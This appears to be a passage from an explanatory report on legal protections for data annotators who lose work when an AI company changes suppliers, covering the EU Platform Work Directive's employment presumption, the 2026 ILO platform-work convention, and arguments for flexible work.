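In the European Union, a worker's best chance of getting notice or severance may be to gain legal recognition as an employee. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a commentator's blog post, explains the central rule of the Platform Work Directive, which EU governments adopted in October 2024. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment, and the platform must prove that the worker is self-employed. A worker recognized as an employee gains whatever rights national law gives employees who lose their jobs.

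Whether an annotator would win an employment-status claim depends on how the platform runs the work. Detailed instructions, target times and software that tracks every minute suggest control, while freedom to choose one's hours and to work for competitors suggests independence. An annotator who does a few comparisons on a Sunday has a weaker case than one whose managers threaten to remove them for working too slowly.

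The directive also gives workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Workers could use these rights to find out whether an algorithm has stopped sending them tasks or the buyer has stopped ordering work, since the two look the same on their screens.

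Most EU workers will have to wait for the directive's protection, because all but four governments missed the December 2, 2026 deadline to write it into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries with laws in place. Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*) adds Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating legislation, and unions warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labor laws.

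The directive governs platform work carried out in the EU, so an annotator in Nairobi or Texas gains little from it, even when the buyer is European.

### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labor standards, has adopted rules that could apply much more widely. On June 12, 2026, its members approved the first global treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the treaty covers online data labeling, and that the United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained.

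The text of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to employees and self-employed workers, but it contains no right to notice, severance or a portable rating. This table applies its most relevant articles to the annotator whose buyer has switched:

| Article | What it requires | Effect for this worker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Full and timely payment, and at least the minimum wage for employees. Governments must consider extending the minimum wage to the self-employed | Protects pay for finished tasks |
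| 12 | Social security on terms no worse than for others with the same employment status | Helps if self-employed people in the country can get unemployment benefits |
| 15 | A written explanation of significant automated decisions that reduce access to work, and a review of automated suspensions and terminations | Helps if an algorithm cut off the tasks |
| 17 | A ban on suspending or ending someone's work on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | Helps if the platform singled the worker out unlawfully |

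De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, interprets the treaty's protections broadly. He argues that blocking a worker's access to tasks can count as suspension even if the account stays open, and that "unlawful" grounds include arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable ones. De Stefano, a law professor who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, calls the analysis preliminary, so national courts may interpret the treaty more narrowly.

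Even the generous reading probably doesn't help workers when managers at an AI company decide to buy fewer human labels, because no automated system made that decision and buying a cheaper service is not normally unlawful. A worker has a better claim if the platform's software gave the remaining tasks to other people. Article 15 could then require the platform to explain which scores or ratings it used.

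The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect 12 months after two have done so. It therefore cannot apply anywhere before June 2027. The ILO also ran out of time to finish an accompanying recommendation with more detailed guidance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* notes that the treaty leaves disputes over pay, social protection and employment status unsettled. Leaving them unsettled may make the treaty easier to ratify, but a government could comply while giving self-employed annotators very little.

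The treaty's support for collective bargaining may be its most useful contribution. Governments that ratify it must promote freedom of association and collective bargaining for all platform workers, including self-employed ones. A union could then negotiate for the notice and severance that the treaty leaves out.

### The case for leaving flexible work alone

Companies that supply annotators argue that people choose this work because it is flexible. In the Outlier survey, 91% said that flexibility drew them to it. Scale AI reports that two in ten respondents had a disability, and one respondent valued being able to work or rest depending on their symptoms. Caregivers can fit tasks around a child's day, and students can stop during exams. A job with fixed shifts would exclude some of these people.

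Some evidence of what flexibility is worth comes from a 2021 study of food delivery workers, cited by Oxford Economics. Forcing workers out of their preferred shift was equivalent, on average, to cutting their weekly earnings by 5.3%. For an annotator earning $435 a week, that would be about $23, though this is only a rough guide because delivery work differs from annotation.

Rules can also reduce the number of people a platform accepts. If a platform owed severance to everyone who had ever completed a task, it might turn away applicants who wanted only a few hours a month. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' representatives argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules during the ILO negotiations.

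These are good arguments against compulsory shifts and giving every occasional worker the full rights of an employee. They are much weaker against paying people on time, explaining why their tasks have stopped or letting them organize, since none of these requires anyone to work fixed hours. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade, points out that the ILO treaty does not ban self-employment or any business model. The survey answers also concern workers' freedom to choose their hours, not a buyer's freedom to end a project overnight, and a caregiver who values flexible hours can still want a month's notice before losing the income.

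A minimum number of hours could separate regular workers from occasional ones. If notice rights started at an average of 20 hours a week, they would cover a little under half of the annotators in the Outlier survey. The rule would need to count hours across platforms, because someone who works ten hours a week on each of three platforms depends on annotation as much as someone who works 30 hours on one.
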